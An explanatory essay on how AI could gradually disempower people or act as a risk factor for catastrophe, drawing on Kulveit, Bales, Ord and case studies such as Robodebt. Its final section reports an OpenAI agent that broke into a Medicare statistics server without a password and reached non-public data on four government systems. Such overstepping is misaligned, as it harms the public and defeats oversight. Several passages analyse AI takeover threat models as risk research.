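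The government's reasons to invest in people also change as its tax revenue shifts from wages to profits. Suppose a school program costs 10 billion a year and raises wages by 10%. Before the shift, it brings in 18 billion in extra tax and pays for itself. After the shift, it brings in only 6 billion and loses money. A data center subsidy that costs the same and raises profits by 5% would bring in 4 billion in extra tax before the shift and 18 billion after it. A finance minister who looked only at the budget would then cut the school program and fund the subsidy.

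Yet the country could easily afford to look after everyone. Workers' income after tax has fallen by 280 billion. The government's extra revenue covers 160 billion of that, and raising the tax on profits from 20% to just under 27% would cover the rest. The difficulty is that the government now has much less to lose if it chooses not to help.

### What oil states can and can't tell us

Some governments already get most of their income from sources other than their citizens' work. Political scientists call them rentier states, and oil producers are the standard example. Ross (2015), in *What Have We Learned about the Resource Curse?*, reviewed hundreds of studies and concluded that petroleum makes authoritarian governments last longer, increases certain kinds of corruption, and helps trigger violent conflict in poorer countries.

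*Taxation, non-tax revenue and democracy* (Prichard, Salardi and Segal, 2018) is closer to the tax example. Researchers had long disagreed about the resource curse, partly because their data on government revenue were poor. With better data on where governments got their money, Prichard and colleagues found a large political effect across many statistical methods. The effect came from changes in government revenue, not from resource income as such. We would expect this if a government answers to taxpayers partly because it needs them.

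Some oil states were autocratic before anyone found oil, so oil did not make them autocratic. The cause could also run the other way, because people may pay taxes more willingly once courts and parliaments limit what rulers can do with the money. Evidence that oil helps dictators survive also doesn't show that it ends democracies. Norway, for example, was a democracy when it found oil and has remained one. The research therefore supports the claim that a change in revenue can weaken accountability, but gives much less support to the claim that established democracies would stop representing their citizens.

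The comparison with oil states could understate the risk to citizens, because an oil-rich ruler still needs human soldiers, police and officials, and AI might replace all of them. On the other hand, power might be less concentrated than in many oil states, which own their oil companies, because private companies own most of the leading AI systems. A government would have to bargain with these companies for its revenue, so the ruler would not gain all the power. But ordinary citizens might gain nothing from that, because the companies would have the leverage that taxpayers once had.

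*Position: Token Taxes Can Mitigate AI's Economic Risks* (2026) uses the same comparison to argue for acting quickly. It proposes taxing AI use by the token, a small unit of the text that a language model processes, before AI has displaced so many workers that governments lose their reason to care about citizens. The timing makes sense, but the tax would not restore that reason. The revenue would come from AI, so it would pay for people's needs while making the government depend on citizens even less. People would also need other protection, such as a constitutional right to a share of the money.

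### How the three systems reinforce one another

If the economy alone stopped needing people, they could use the state to protect themselves, for example by taxing AI or reserving some jobs for humans. People ignored by politicians could organize a protest movement. Kulveit and colleagues argue that these defenses may fail together, because pressure on one system spreads to the others.

Companies that profit from replacing workers have an incentive to lobby for laws that allow it and to pay for advertising that makes it seem normal. When this succeeds, they earn more and can spend more on the next campaign. A government that relies on their taxes has less reason to refuse. The government may also use AI to shape what citizens believe, which makes it harder for people to organize. *Policy myopia as a mechanism of gradual disempowerment in Post-AGI governance* adds that visible emergencies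 can use up officials' attention, so that they rush to rescue a collapsing industry while people's slower loss of economic influence continues.

Each of these links exists in some form today, since companies lobby and governments use propaganda, but their strength is uncertain. Job losses might instead lead to angry voters and strict laws, in which case the economy would push the state in the opposite direction. *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) points out that the argument also assumes uninterrupted AI progress, though people might resist it.

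### Why obedient AI would not be enough

Kulveit and colleagues argue that people could lose influence even if every AI system were aligned, meaning that it pursued the goals its designers or users intended. Suppose that ten companies each have an AI manager that does exactly what the owners ask, and that each owner asks it to stay competitive. Each manager replaces the staff with machines because the other nine are doing so. The workers at all ten companies lose their jobs even though every manager followed its instructions, and perhaps none of the owners wanted that overall result.

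The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, in *The Risk of Gradual Disempowerment from AI*, considers this a major danger even if humanity survives the more dramatic ones, and knows of no good solution. A reader commented on the post that corrigible AI, which lets people correct it or shut it down, might address exactly this problem. It would certainly help, because people could still reverse a decision to hand something over. But an owner who switched off the AI manager while nine competitors kept theirs would lose money. Corrigible AI would let each owner turn back, but it wouldn't give any of them a reason to do so alone, so they would also need an agreement or a law. AI advisers might help people negotiate one, or help the companies defeat it.

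### Bales's two related routes

Bales describes two outcomes that resemble gradual disempowerment but differ in who ends up in charge. In the first, extreme power concentration, a small group keeps control. Unequal access to AI gives some people, companies and countries an early advantage, which they use to gain more. Autonomous weapons and surveillance let autocrats rule with little public cooperation. Disinformation and weak institutions make it harder to respond with measures such as breaking up monopolies. Bales thinks the result could be totalitarian states, companies with vast political power, or a few nations that dominate the rest. Some people would still have plenty of influence, but if the arrangement lasted indefinitely, humanity could miss out on a much better future.

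In the second case, which Bales calls systemic control loss, nobody keeps control. Groups hand decisions to AI because it is better, cheaper or faster, and groups that refuse fall behind. Eventually AI makes most of the decisions that shape society.

He gives two reasons why capable and obedient systems could still produce bad results. First, many would serve narrow interests, such as one company's profits, and their competition could enrich a few people at the expense of the many or waste resources on conflict. Second, they might work best with targets that are easy to measure. Governments care about well-being but measure gross domestic product (GDP), the total value of what a country produces, and a heavily polluting industry can raise GDP while making life worse. Similarly, a scholar could collect citations by publishing papers with errors, since other scholars would write replies, but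 this would not improve the scholarship. A person chasing a poor target may notice the problem and stop, but a powerful system that pursues the same target single-mindedly could do far more damage first.

Governments already chase GDP and companies already pursue narrow interests, but Bales replies that AI could make this worse by concentrating power, removing human preferences from more decisions, and acting on a larger scale. We also have some idea of what human-run societies are like, but none of what an AI-run one would be like. This last point is weaker, because uncertainty includes the possibility that things turn out better. Bales also explains why people might not step in. Elites could be benefiting, any group that gave up AI alone would fall behind, and people might have forgotten the necessary skills or be unable to keep up with the decisions.

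*Reframing AI Loss of Control* (2026) draws on another work by Bales to distinguish three ways AI could disempower people. AI systems could dominate people by exercising power over them, incapacitate them by undermining their ability to get what they want, or disenfranchise them by playing the key role in deciding humanity's future. Kulveit's scenario requires only incapacitation and disenfranchisement. Disenfranchisement is the hardest of the three to recognize as a harm because it could occur even while everybody was comfortable.

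### Is any of this new?

Gradual disempowerment can be seen as a new name for an old complaint about wealth and power. Ordinary people have never had much control over large institutions. Even in a democracy, a majority that wants a company to switch off a data center may not get its way, and rightly so, because courts protect property. Companies broke laws and rich people bought influence long before AI.

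Kulveit and colleagues can accept most of this. Earlier shifts moved power from some people to others, and the winners still needed workers, soldiers and customers. AI could remove that need, which makes our survival of past shifts less reassuring. But citizens have more power than the data center example suggests, because legislators can usually pass a law if a very large majority cares enough about an issue.

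The objection exposes a real gap, because there is no agreed measure of how much influence people have now. Sienicki and Sienicki propose a scale from 0, for no meaningful human influence, to 1, for strong influence, but acknowledge that using it requires judgments about which kinds of influence matter and whose interests count. A country where a few billionaires decide everything might score high on human influence even though most people there have very little. In a comment on *Gradual Disempowerment*, the original version of the argument, a reader also asks for more concrete scenarios and evidence, and mentions rentier states as one of the places where it does offer some.

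### Could owners and voters keep control?

People can have power without working. Shareholders can replace a chief executive without knowing how to run the company, and retired people vote. *Thoughts on gradual disempowerment* accepts that states may stop caring about citizens whose labor has no value, but says it is hard to see how the leaders of states and top AI companies could lose power unless their AI is misaligned. The real danger would then be that a few people have too much power.

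Duvenaud argues that ownership doesn't guarantee lasting control. His examples are aristocrats and monarchs, who owned the land and held the titles but lost most of their power as the economy came to depend on other people. An owner who can't understand what an AI manager is doing, and who would lose money by interfering, may end up in a similar position.

This answer is much more convincing for owners who face competition than for those who don't. A company with many rivals may have to hand over every decision that AI can make faster, but a monopolist or a world government could accept slower decisions and keep humans in charge. Bales's two routes are therefore in some tension, because the more concentrated power becomes, the less its holders have to give it up to machines. Either outcome would be terrible for most people, but the remedies could conflict, since breaking up a monopoly would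 reduce concentration but increase the competitive pressure to delegate.

Voters have a stronger case than owners, at least at first. *How to Count AIs* (2026) proposes "A-corps", legal entities that would hold assets and make it possible to assign liability for what AI agents do. It responds to the worry that this would hasten disempowerment by arguing that voters could ban AI from critical sectors. They could also license A-corps and let them grow only if they had a record of trustworthy behavior, or require developers to train AI in varied ways so that the systems don't all share the same goals. Kulveit's argument doesn't show that voters can't do these things now, so the objection holds if people act early. But it does give a reason to think that voters may find it harder later, when companies have more money to oppose them and the government needs them less.

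### Would a peaceful loss of power be bad?

Matthew Barnett, who has written about AI and wages for the research group Epoch AI, raised a different objection in a reply to Kulveit's *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025), which is that gradual and peaceful disempowerment could be good. Like Duvenaud, he uses the example of the aristocracy, but draws the opposite lesson. Aristocrats lost relative power in the industrial revolution, yet many lived no worse, and everyone else generally gained. AIs may also be moral patients, meaning beings whose interests count for their own sake. We think it's good that children grow up and pursue their own goals, and Barnett would say the same of AIs, as long as they do it peacefully and lawfully.

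Ian Turner asked what people could still offer in trade once machines could do nearly everything better. Barnett answered that they would own land, businesses and investments, and could live on these as retired people do. He argued that the law would protect them, as it does now. Any individual is helpless against the rest of society combined, but because of legal institutions, few people live in fear of it.

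Turner was not convinced that human laws could bind AIs far more intelligent than people, and asked whether chimpanzees could have set up a legal system that kept humans out of their habitat. He also doubted that human wealth would last, because AIs that managed capital better than people did might eventually own all of it.

A simple calculation partly supports both of them. Suppose that people own 99% of all wealth and AIs own 1%, and that human wealth grows by 5% a year after living expenses while AI wealth grows by 10%. AIs would own half of everything after about 99 years, but people would be more than 120 times as rich as they were at the start. Barnett is right that losing a share doesn't have to mean getting poorer. But people would keep their wealth only as long as the law protected it, and their power to defend that law would shrink along with their share.

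Whether the AIs have interests at all may matter even more. If they are conscious and flourishing, a future in which they have most of the power might be good, and whether it counted as an existential catastrophe would depend on whether "humanity's prospects" include those of the minds that people create. But unconscious machines could replace people just as well, and then nobody would have gained what people had lost. Barnett's argument therefore can't justify letting disempowerment proceed before we know whether the AIs we are building are conscious.

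### How the argument developed in 2026

The original argument was about machines competing with people. *Who's in Charge?* (2026), co-written by Douglas and Duvenaud, describes a competition that begins earlier, between people working alone and people working with AI. The paper studies "situational disempowerment" in real chatbot conversations, where relying on an AI can distort what users believe, value or do. If human-AI teams outperform people working alone but their work reflects human values less well, economically and culturally important work could drift away from those values even though people took part in all of it.

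This makes the argument easier to test, because such teams already exist. Researchers could give the same task, such as drafting a housing policy, to people working alone and to people with an AI assistant, and ask both groups a month later whether the result reflected what they cared about. If the assisted group was just as satisfied, that would count against this version of the argument. The assisted group might even be more satisfied, since people who know little about housing may express their own values better with help.

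CBS News brought the idea to a wider public in *The AI doom scenario you've never heard of* (2026), which reported that researchers think the time to prepare is now and that one of them called it "a civilization-scale problem." In the 80,000 Hours interview recorded in August 2025, Duvenaud put the chance of "doom" by 2100, meaning the destruction of much of what humanity values, at 70–80%, according to Wiblin's summary. That is a personal estimate, and neither the oil research nor the study of chatbot conversations comes close to establishing such a figure.

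## How could everyday harms make other catastrophes more likely?

In a more modest form of the escalation argument, AI's effects on society make it harder to prevent or survive some other catastrophe, such as an engineered pandemic or a nuclear war, but never cause a collapse or a permanent loss of power by themselves. Smoking is dangerous in a similar way, since it kills people by making cancer and heart disease more likely.

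This version is easier to defend, because its defenders don't have to explain how unemployment or disinformation could destroy humanity on its own. But a harm that makes pandemics or nuclear war more likely is an existential danger only if those catastrophes could permanently end humanity's prospects.

### What a risk factor is

A risk factor is a condition that makes an existential catastrophe more likely without itself being one. Toby Ord set out the idea in *The Precipice*, and his main example is war between great powers. Such a war might leave humanity's future intact, but it could push countries to use nuclear weapons or invent worse ones. Ord calls a condition that lowers the risk a security factor.

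To measure a risk factor, Ord imagines pressing a button that removes it from the coming century. The factor's contribution is the amount by which total existential risk would then fall. If X is an existential catastrophe and F is the risk factor, then

contribution of F = P(X) − P(X without F)

In the 2020 80,000 Hours interview *Toby Ord on the precipice and humanity's potential futures*, Ord guesses that removing great-power war would eliminate about a tenth of all existential risk over the next century. He puts the total risk at one in six, so it would fall from 16.7% to 15%. On these figures, great-power war adds far more risk than asteroids do, even though an asteroid could kill everyone directly and a war probably would not.

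The same contribution can be written as

P(F) × [P(X with F) − P(X without F)]

so a factor may matter little either because it is unlikely or because it changes little when it occurs.

The contributions of different factors can add up to more than the total risk. Suppose a catastrophe would happen only if governments distrusted one another and the public also distrusted scientists. Removing either kind of distrust would prevent it, so each contributes the whole risk. Estimating a factor's contribution also requires isolating the effect of removing that factor alone. If a country with little disinformation copes well with an epidemic, the reason may be that it also has better hospitals.

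### A shock and a failed response

A simple calculation shows how AI could raise the risk without causing any disasters. All the numbers are illustrative. Suppose that each year there is a 2% chance of a grave shock, such as an engineered pandemic, and a 5% chance that society's response to a shock fails so badly that the damage is permanent. The chance of catastrophe in any one year is 2% × 5%, or 0.1%. Over 50 years it is

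1 − (1 − 0.001)^50 ≈ 4.9%

If neglected harms double the chance that the response fails, the 50-year figure rises to about 9.5%, even though shocks are no more common.

| Yearly chance of a shock | Chance that the response fails | Chance of catastrophe over 50 years |
|---|---|---|
| 2% | 2.5% | 2.5% |
| 2% | 5% | 4.9% |
| 2% | 5.5% | 5.4% |
| 2% | 10% | 9.5% |
| 4% | 10% | 18.2% |

In Ord's terms, harms that double the failure rate contribute about 4.6 percentage points, while harms that raise it by a tenth contribute half a point. The last row also doubles the shocks themselves, which could happen if AI helped people make dangerous pathogens. The top row covers the possibility that AI improves the response instead, for example by speeding up vaccine development.

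People would find it very hard to notice that the failure rate had doubled. A society in this example faces an average of one grave shock in 50 years, and its chance of getting through that shock falls from 95% to 90%. Surviving one crisis would therefore be almost no evidence that its institutions were as strong as before.

The result depends heavily on what counts as failure. Many governments handled COVID-19 badly without ending humanity's prospects. If only one failure in ten were permanent, the 50-year risk would be 0.5%, and doubling the failure rate would raise it to 1%. The calculation also treats each year as independent, but a badly handled shock could leave society weaker for the next one.

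### A map of the pathways

*Current and Near-Term AI as a Potential Existential Risk Factor* (Bucknall and Dori-Hacohen, 2022) applies Ord's idea to AI that already exists or that developers have a clear path to building. Arrows in the paper's causal diagram run from AI, through AI's effects on power and information, to the main sources of existential risk.

Relations between states have the widest effects in the diagram. In 2021 an American government commission warned that the country's technological lead was under threat, and that AI was making cyberattacks and disinformation by Russia, China and others more dangerous. Rivals who fear falling behind may skip safety precautions, build autonomous weapons and stop cooperating on other problems. This can happen even if the fear is mistaken, because governments act on what they believe about their rivals. In a war, they might use nuclear or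 biological weapons. International safeguards against biological weapons are weak. Bucknall and Dori-Hacohen repeat Ord's observation that the Biological Weapons Convention had a yearly budget of $1.4 million, less than that of an average McDonald's restaurant.

A race could also make a future AI system more dangerous. Developers who hurry to beat a rival company or country may release a system before they know whether it is aligned.

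Technology companies can weaken governments' ability to deal with any of these risks. When Australia proposed in 2021 that platforms should pay for news, Facebook restricted Australian news outlets and Google threatened to withdraw its search engine from the country. The two sides eventually reached an agreement. This shows that a company can bargain hard with a state, but not that it can stop a state from preparing for a pandemic. The paper also compares Alphabet's yearly revenue of $183 billion with countries' GDP, which would rank the company 54th. This comparison exaggerates Alphabet's size because revenue includes payments to suppliers, which GDP excludes.

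The concern between states and their citizens is surveillance. Amazon's Ring doorbell business, for instance, had partnerships with more than 2,000 American police departments. Bucknall and Dori-Hacohen connect surveillance to only one outcome, a lasting repressive regime. Such a regime would itself be an existential catastrophe, so surveillance is more a direct route to catastrophe than a factor that makes other catastrophes more likely.

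The information people see affects several risks at once. Social media companies use AI to hold people's attention, and emotional or divisive material often holds it best. A misinformed and polarized public may ignore health advice, fail to agree that the climate is changing, or elect politicians who refuse to compromise.

AI also affects the climate directly through the energy it uses. The paper cites an estimate that training one language model released 300,000 kilograms of carbon dioxide, equivalent to 125 round-trip flights between New York and Beijing. But the world emits tens of billions of tonnes a year, so one model of that size hardly matters, and the effect depends on the energy use of the whole industry.

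Bucknall and Dori-Hacohen suggest, very tentatively, that the diagram shows which effects deserve most attention. Tension between states is linked to five of their six sources of risk, and surveillance to only one. Counting these links is a reasonable way to decide where to look first, but one strong link to a likely catastrophe could matter more than five weak ones. Bucknall and Dori-Hacohen, like Bales, mostly leave AI's benefits aside, so their paper doesn't show whether AI raises or lowers existential risk overall.

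*Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) also maps causal pathways, including geopolitical and environmental ones, to find measures that might interrupt each of them. It sets a lower threshold for catastrophe, at several million deaths or severe disruption of the global order.

### Two chains, link by link

Sienicki and Sienicki stress that evidence for one link in a pathway doesn't automatically support the others, so the tables below label each link separately. "Measured" means that researchers have measured the effect, "argued" means that there are good reasons or precedents for it, and "conjectured" means that it goes well beyond anything anyone has observed. Bucknall and Dori-Hacohen don't measure any of the links themselves. The labels reflect the case they make, except for the one link that clinical trials have tested.

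In the pandemic chain, AI weakens the public's response to a disease.

| Link | Status |
|---|---|
| AI-driven feeds and AI-made fakes expose more people to false health claims | Argued |
| People who see these claims trust health authorities less | Argued |
| People with less trust refuse vaccines, masks or quarantine | Argued |
| Fewer vaccinations lead to more severe illness and death | Measured, for COVID-19 vaccines |
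| In a much deadlier pandemic, a poor response causes permanent collapse or extinction | Conjectured |

COVID-19 makes the middle of this chain believable, since false claims about vaccines spread widely on social media while governments were asking people to get vaccinated. But the causation could partly run the other way, because people who already distrust officials may look for claims that confirm their distrust. If so, removing AI would make less difference than the chain suggests.

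The last link is also doubtful because people might behave very differently if a disease killed a third of those it infected. Many who refused a COVID-19 vaccine would probably accept one against a disease they could see killing their neighbors. Fear would then counteract vaccine refusal, though it might do so too late if the disease spread before it caused symptoms.

Bucknall and Dori-Hacohen argue that an uncontrolled AI race between two nuclear states could make a first strike more likely. For example, leaders might have less time to decide.

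| Link | Status |
|---|---|
| Governments see AI as a source of military advantage and race to develop it | Argued |
| The race makes each side more suspicious of the other | Argued |
| Leaders who fear a disabling first strike or cyberattack allow themselves less time to check a warning | Argued |
| With less time, they are more likely to mistake a false alarm for an attack and launch | Argued |
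| The nuclear war that follows permanently destroys humanity's prospects | Conjectured |

A false alarm in September 1983 shows the value of time. A Soviet early-warning system reported incoming American missiles, and Stanislav Petrov, the officer on duty, correctly judged that the report was wrong. If Soviet procedure had required an immediate response, his doubts might not have mattered. But we can't infer from one incident how often shorter deadlines would lead to war, and better AI could also give leaders more time by detecting false alarms sooner.

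Nuclear war could cause a nuclear winter, in which smoke blocks sunlight and crops fail around the world. There is much stronger evidence for mass famine than for extinction or a permanent collapse.

Rivalry between nuclear powers also has many causes besides AI. Ord writes that Russia's invasion of Ukraine brought those powers substantially closer to nuclear war, though not as close as the Cuban missile crisis did. That danger would have existed without AI. In his formula, AI's contribution is only the part of the risk that would disappear without it.

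### Taking over a weakened society

Societal harms could also make AI takeover, the best-known AI catastrophe, easier. Bales points out that traditional arguments about takeover rely on a system that is extremely capable, so that it can seize control, and extremely power-seeking, so that it tries despite the danger of failing. Skeptics often doubt one of these assumptions, and they may also expect humans with their own AI tools to defeat an attempt.

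These doubts are weaker if society is already in a polycrisis and has handed most of its important decisions to AI. A less capable AI could then succeed, because it would have little left to seize and people would be slower to recognize the danger, agree on what to do and act together.

An AI system would also need less desire for power to attack a weakened society, because the attempt would be less risky. If the system has a 1% chance of success, an attempt is worthwhile only if it would gain at least 99 times as much from success as it would lose from failure. If the chance is 50%, it only has to gain as much as it would lose. These numbers are illustrative, but they show why a system that would never attack a strong society might attack a weak one.

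Bales says this is not an independent argument for takeover, and it still needs an explanation of why an AI system would seek power. The argument also depends on how a society is weakened. Constant blackouts and broken supply chains would hinder an AI system too, because it needs electricity, chips and repairs. The argument is strongest for a society whose machines run well but whose people can no longer coordinate.

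Someone who expects vastly superhuman AI could reply that the state of society is irrelevant. If a system can outthink every government and invent weapons that nobody can counter, it will defeat a healthy society as well as a divided one, and restoring trust in parliaments won't help.

For a system that powerful, the reply is right about the takeover itself. Social weakness changes the outcome only for AI in a middle range, capable enough to defeat a weakened society but not a strong one. How much social weakness matters depends on how long AI stays in this range and whether any system tries to seize power during that time. If AI capabilities skip this range, Bales's point has little practical importance.

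But society's condition could still affect whether anyone builds such a system. Governments that trust one another can more easily agree to slow AI development, and a company that isn't in a race is freer to delay a release. The objection therefore doesn't rule out the diagram's arrow from rivalry to unaligned AI, even if a healthy society would still lose to such a system once it was built.

### Is everything a risk factor?

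Almost any social problem can be connected to catastrophe by a speculative chain of events. Bad schools produce voters who understand less science, and those voters may elect leaders who prepare badly for a pandemic. If such a connection were enough to make bad schools an existential risk factor, almost every social problem would be one, and the term would no longer distinguish some problems from others.

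Ord anticipated much of this problem. He told 80,000 Hours that the idea is "a dangerous observation", because people might use it to justify general good works they already wanted to do. A factor may be real but small, or large but subject to so many influences that one more person working on it makes hardly any difference.

Ord compares risk factors by size, measuring them in the same units as the risks themselves, percentage points of existential risk. This makes it easier to see when a dramatic-sounding factor adds little risk. His treatment of climate change is an example. Suppose there is a one-in-twenty chance of extreme warming, and that it would multiply the risk from natural pandemics by ten. Ord puts that pandemic risk at only one in 10,000 per century, so extreme warming would contribute about 0.0045 percentage points. By contrast, he thinks the strain of ordinary climate change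 on governments might raise the largest risks by a tenth. If it did this to the risk from unaligned AI, which he puts at one in ten, removing the strain would lower that risk to about 9.1%. The strain would therefore contribute about 0.9 points, roughly 200 times as much as extreme warming would through pandemics.

Likewise, a harm from AI that slightly worsens a large risk can matter far more than one that greatly worsens a tiny risk. Distrust between nuclear powers, or between the public and health authorities, therefore deserves more attention than a harm that would only make it harder to respond to a supervolcano. Ord is also skeptical of scenarios that require two unlikely disasters to coincide, unless one makes the other much more likely.

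This answers the objection in principle, but the sizes are mostly guesses. *A critique of The Precipice*, which four members of the effective altruism movement wrote as an exercise in criticizing the book, argues that there is no evidence that forecasts are useful more than about five years ahead. It adds that Ord offers several ways to judge a risk's importance without a rule for combining them. People could therefore choose the standard that supports what they already believe. One person could put AI first because it has the highest probability, and another could put nuclear war first because it might come sooner and is also a risk factor.

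Rough numbers can still help expose a weak claim, because estimating them requires its defender to name the catastrophe, the mechanism and the size of the effect. Porcha Woodruff's wrongful arrest after a face recognition error was a serious injustice, and police should prevent such arrests whether or not they affect the risk of extinction. But someone who called such errors an existential risk factor would have to say which catastrophe they make more likely, and none of the pathways that Bucknall and Dori-Hacohen describe depends on them.

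## What has happened when harms from automated systems were ignored?

The escalation argument works only if neglected harms grow and correction is too weak or too late. Four cases offer some evidence on both points. In each, people knew or could have known about a fault in an automated system and did too little about it. The first two, a Dutch hunt for benefit fraud and an Australian debt-collection scheme, involved simple automation, far less capable than a modern chatbot. They can show how governments behave when a machine makes mistakes, but not much about what advanced AI would do.

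### The Dutch childcare benefits scandal

From 2005, the Dutch tax authority paid parents a childcare allowance in advance and sometimes didn't check their claims until five years later. Before the system began, advisers at the Council of State, which is also the highest court for benefit disputes, had recommended a hardship clause to let officials depart from the rules in extreme cases. The cabinet refused because it wanted the authority to run like a machine, according to *Unprecedented injustice* (2020), the report of a parliamentary inquiry by the Dutch House of Representatives.

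The search for fraud intensified in 2013, after the media revealed that a Bulgarian gang had used fake addresses to collect Dutch benefits. A risk model trained on past correct and incorrect applications flagged suspicious ones for staff to check. One of its several dozen indicators was whether the applicant was a Dutch citizen, and the country's data protection authority later found the process discriminatory. Separately, a special team investigated childcare agencies. When the team suspected an agency, the tax authority could stop the allowance of every parent who used it. Officials said 80% of these parents were in the wrong and 20% were innocent, but they had no figures to support this.

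If staff found an error, even a missing signature, the authority reclaimed the whole year's allowance. A family that had received €12,000 but failed to pay €300 of its own share of the childcare costs would owe the full €12,000. If officials also suspected malice or gross negligence, they refused an affordable repayment plan and demanded the money in 24 equal installments, which would be €500 a month for this family. People who couldn't pay risked losing their cars or homes. Officials suspected between 25,000 and 35,000 people of malice or gross negligence from 2012 to 2019, and a later random check found the suspicion unjustified in 94% of cases.

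The model helped decide whom to check, but the repayment rules, which people wrote and chose to enforce, were also part of the problem. The inquiry's remit excluded the risk profiles, so we can't tell from its findings how many of the victims the model had selected.

Warnings came early. In 2009 the government's lawyer advised the authority to judge each case on its merits and called the strict approach only "arguable", but the authority chose it anyway. Officials warned ministers about its effects in 2012 and 2014, and parents wrote to the social affairs minister in 2013. In March 2017 an internal adviser recommended compensating one group of parents, but managers declined. The National Ombudsman criticized the treatment of the same group that August. A month later, the responsible state secretary, Eric Wiebes, told parliament there was no evidence of unnecessary suffering, an answer he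 later called idiotic.

The policy lasted partly because the authority and the courts reinforced each other. The authority asked the courts to approve its strict reading of the law, and the Council of State did not object. Officials then treated these rulings as proof that the law left them no choice. Wiebes's predecessor, Frans Weekers, at first wanted parents to pay only the contributions they had missed, but dropped the idea after a ruling in 2012. The authority also had a financial reason to be strict, because it received €25 million for extra checks and had to recover that sum every year by reducing incorrect awards.

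Journalists from Trouw and RTL Nieuws finally prompted the authority to re-examine the case. In June 2019 its leaders realized they had wrongly treated the parents as potential fraudsters. The Council of State reversed its position in October, and the cabinet ended the all-or-nothing rule in December, ten years after the lawyer's advice. The whole government resigned in January 2021 (Dutch News, *Full-scale parliamentary inquiry into child benefits scandal*, 2021).

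By then, some parents had lost their jobs, marriages, health or homes. Hundreds of children had been taken from their families, according to NL Times' *Fraud witch hunt report finds Dutch gov’t was “blind to the people”* (2024). *Childcare benefit victims criticise slow pace of redress* (2024) describes one couple still fighting to get their children back that year.

Financial compensation has been substantial but slow, and repairing the harm has already taken more than six years. Of the 69,577 parents who applied, the Dutch government had recognized 43,753 as victims by the end of 2025 and awarded them an average of about €40,400 each, according to the Ministry of Finance's progress report, *Voortgangsrapportage hersteloperatie toeslagen* (2026). The backlog of objections to the government's decisions rose from about 4,700 in April 2023 to 8,600 at the end of 2024, then leveled off. By June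 2026, the government had also received more than 20,000 requests for additional damages.

### Robodebt

Australia's Robodebt scheme used even simpler technology. It compared the income people reported while on benefits with their yearly income in tax records. The records didn't show when someone had earned the money, so the system spread the total evenly over the year.

Suppose someone earns A$2,000 a fortnight for half the year, A$26,000 in total, then loses the job and claims benefits for the other half, correctly reporting no income. Averaged over all 26 fortnights, the earnings come to A$1,000 a fortnight. The person seems to have hidden that amount each fortnight while on benefits, and receives a demand to repay money they were entitled to.

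Australia's social services minister proposed the Robodebt scheme as a budget measure in 2015. It began as a pilot, and later budgets expanded it, according to the *Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme*. By November 2019 it had claimed A$1.73 billion in unlawful debts from more than 400,000 people, Mortgage Business reported. Not all of them paid, and The New Daily (2023) put the amount wrongly recovered at more than A$750 million, from 381,000 people. Some victims described fear and trauma when debt collectors contacted them, and Canberra Daily's *Revealed* links the scheme to a number of suicides.

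The Royal Commission heard that public servants ignored serious questions and advice about whether the Robodebt scheme was legal. According to SBS, Catherine Holmes, who led the commission, wrote that those responsible chose to "double down" and attack people who complained in the media. *RoboDebt Royal Commission Findings*, a 2023 post on the law blog barnoldlaw, also notes damning comments about two outside watchdogs, the offices of the Commonwealth Ombudsman and the Information Commissioner.

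Australia's Federal Court ruled the Robodebt scheme unlawful in 2019, and the government agreed to a A$1.2 billion settlement in 2020. By the time the Royal Commission reported in July 2023, the government had scrapped or repaid most of the debts, though Nicola Field points out in *What you need to know about the Robodebt report* that this didn't compensate people for the stress. The Commission made 57 recommendations. One chapter, which recommended investigating particular politicians and public servants, stayed sealed for nearly two and a half years.

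Holmes doubted that any reform could guarantee against a repeat. In remarks reproduced in the Tasmanian Times' *Report* (2023), she wrote that preventing one "will depend on the will of the government of the day". She also noted that there was very little welfare fraud, although ministers' statements over the years had suggested otherwise.

### Facebook in Myanmar

In Myanmar, Facebook's automated system chose which posts to show people partly by predicting how likely each user was to react, comment or share. Divisive posts often get the most responses, so such a system can give a hateful rumor a large audience even if nobody at the company intends it.

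Researchers and activists began warning Facebook about hate speech in Myanmar in 2013, according to *Why Facebook is losing the war on hate speech in Myanmar*, a 2018 investigation by Steve Stecklow of Reuters. In 2014, two people died in riots in Mandalay after a false rape accusation spread on the platform. In 2015, a visitor to Facebook's headquarters warned that the platform could play the role in Myanmar that radio had played in the Rwandan genocide. Early that year, only two of the people reviewing posts for Facebook could speak Burmese.

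In August 2017, after militants attacked police posts, Myanmar's army began a campaign of killing, rape and arson against the Rohingya, a mostly Muslim minority. Nearly 725,000 people had fled to Bangladesh within a year, according to the 2018 report of the United Nations' Independent International Fact-Finding Mission on Myanmar. The mission considered an estimate of 10,000 deaths conservative.

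It also called Facebook "a useful instrument" for people spreading hate, and its response "slow and ineffective". When the investigators themselves reported a post attacking a human rights defender for allegedly helping them, Facebook told them four times that it didn't break the rules. The company removed the post weeks later, after they went through a personal contact there.

Facebook was one of several causes of the violence against the Rohingya in Myanmar. The country's governments had persecuted the Rohingya for decades and denied most of them citizenship. Soldiers did most of the killing, on orders their commanders could have given without Facebook. The UN mission didn't estimate how much of the violence was due to Facebook, but it asked for an independent study of how far posts had led to it.

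The effect of ranking is even harder to isolate, because hateful posts would still have reached many people if Facebook had shown the newest first. Amnesty International's *The Social Atrocity* (2022) argues that the algorithms actively amplified hatred of the Rohingya, drawing partly on internal company documents about how the platform worked in general. Those documents make amplification plausible, but measuring it in Myanmar would require records of what users there saw and an estimate of what they would have seen without the ranking.

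Facebook hired the consultancy Business for Social Responsibility to write *Human Rights Impact Assessment: Facebook in Myanmar* (2018). When Facebook published the report, it agreed that before 2018 it had not done enough to stop people from using the platform to incite violence. It banned the army's commander-in-chief in August 2018, a year after the worst of the killing, and had about 100 Burmese-speaking reviewers by November. Rohingya refugees later asked the company to fund a $1 million education project in their camps, but according to Amnesty, it declined.

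### The Medicare portal breach of 2026

The most recent case is the only one involving an advanced AI agent. Early on 19 June 2026, Australian time, an OpenAI agent that lacked the usual safeguards was researching medical spending. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reports that the agent tried and failed to get non-public data from one government institute, then turned to a website with statistics on Medicare, Australia's public health insurance. It found a way to make the server run its commands without a password and retrieved both public and non-public data. OpenAI later said it had found no evidence that the agent had accessed patients' records or other personal information. Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI's agent got into a Medicare portal in June* (2026) reports that the agent reached four government systems in all.

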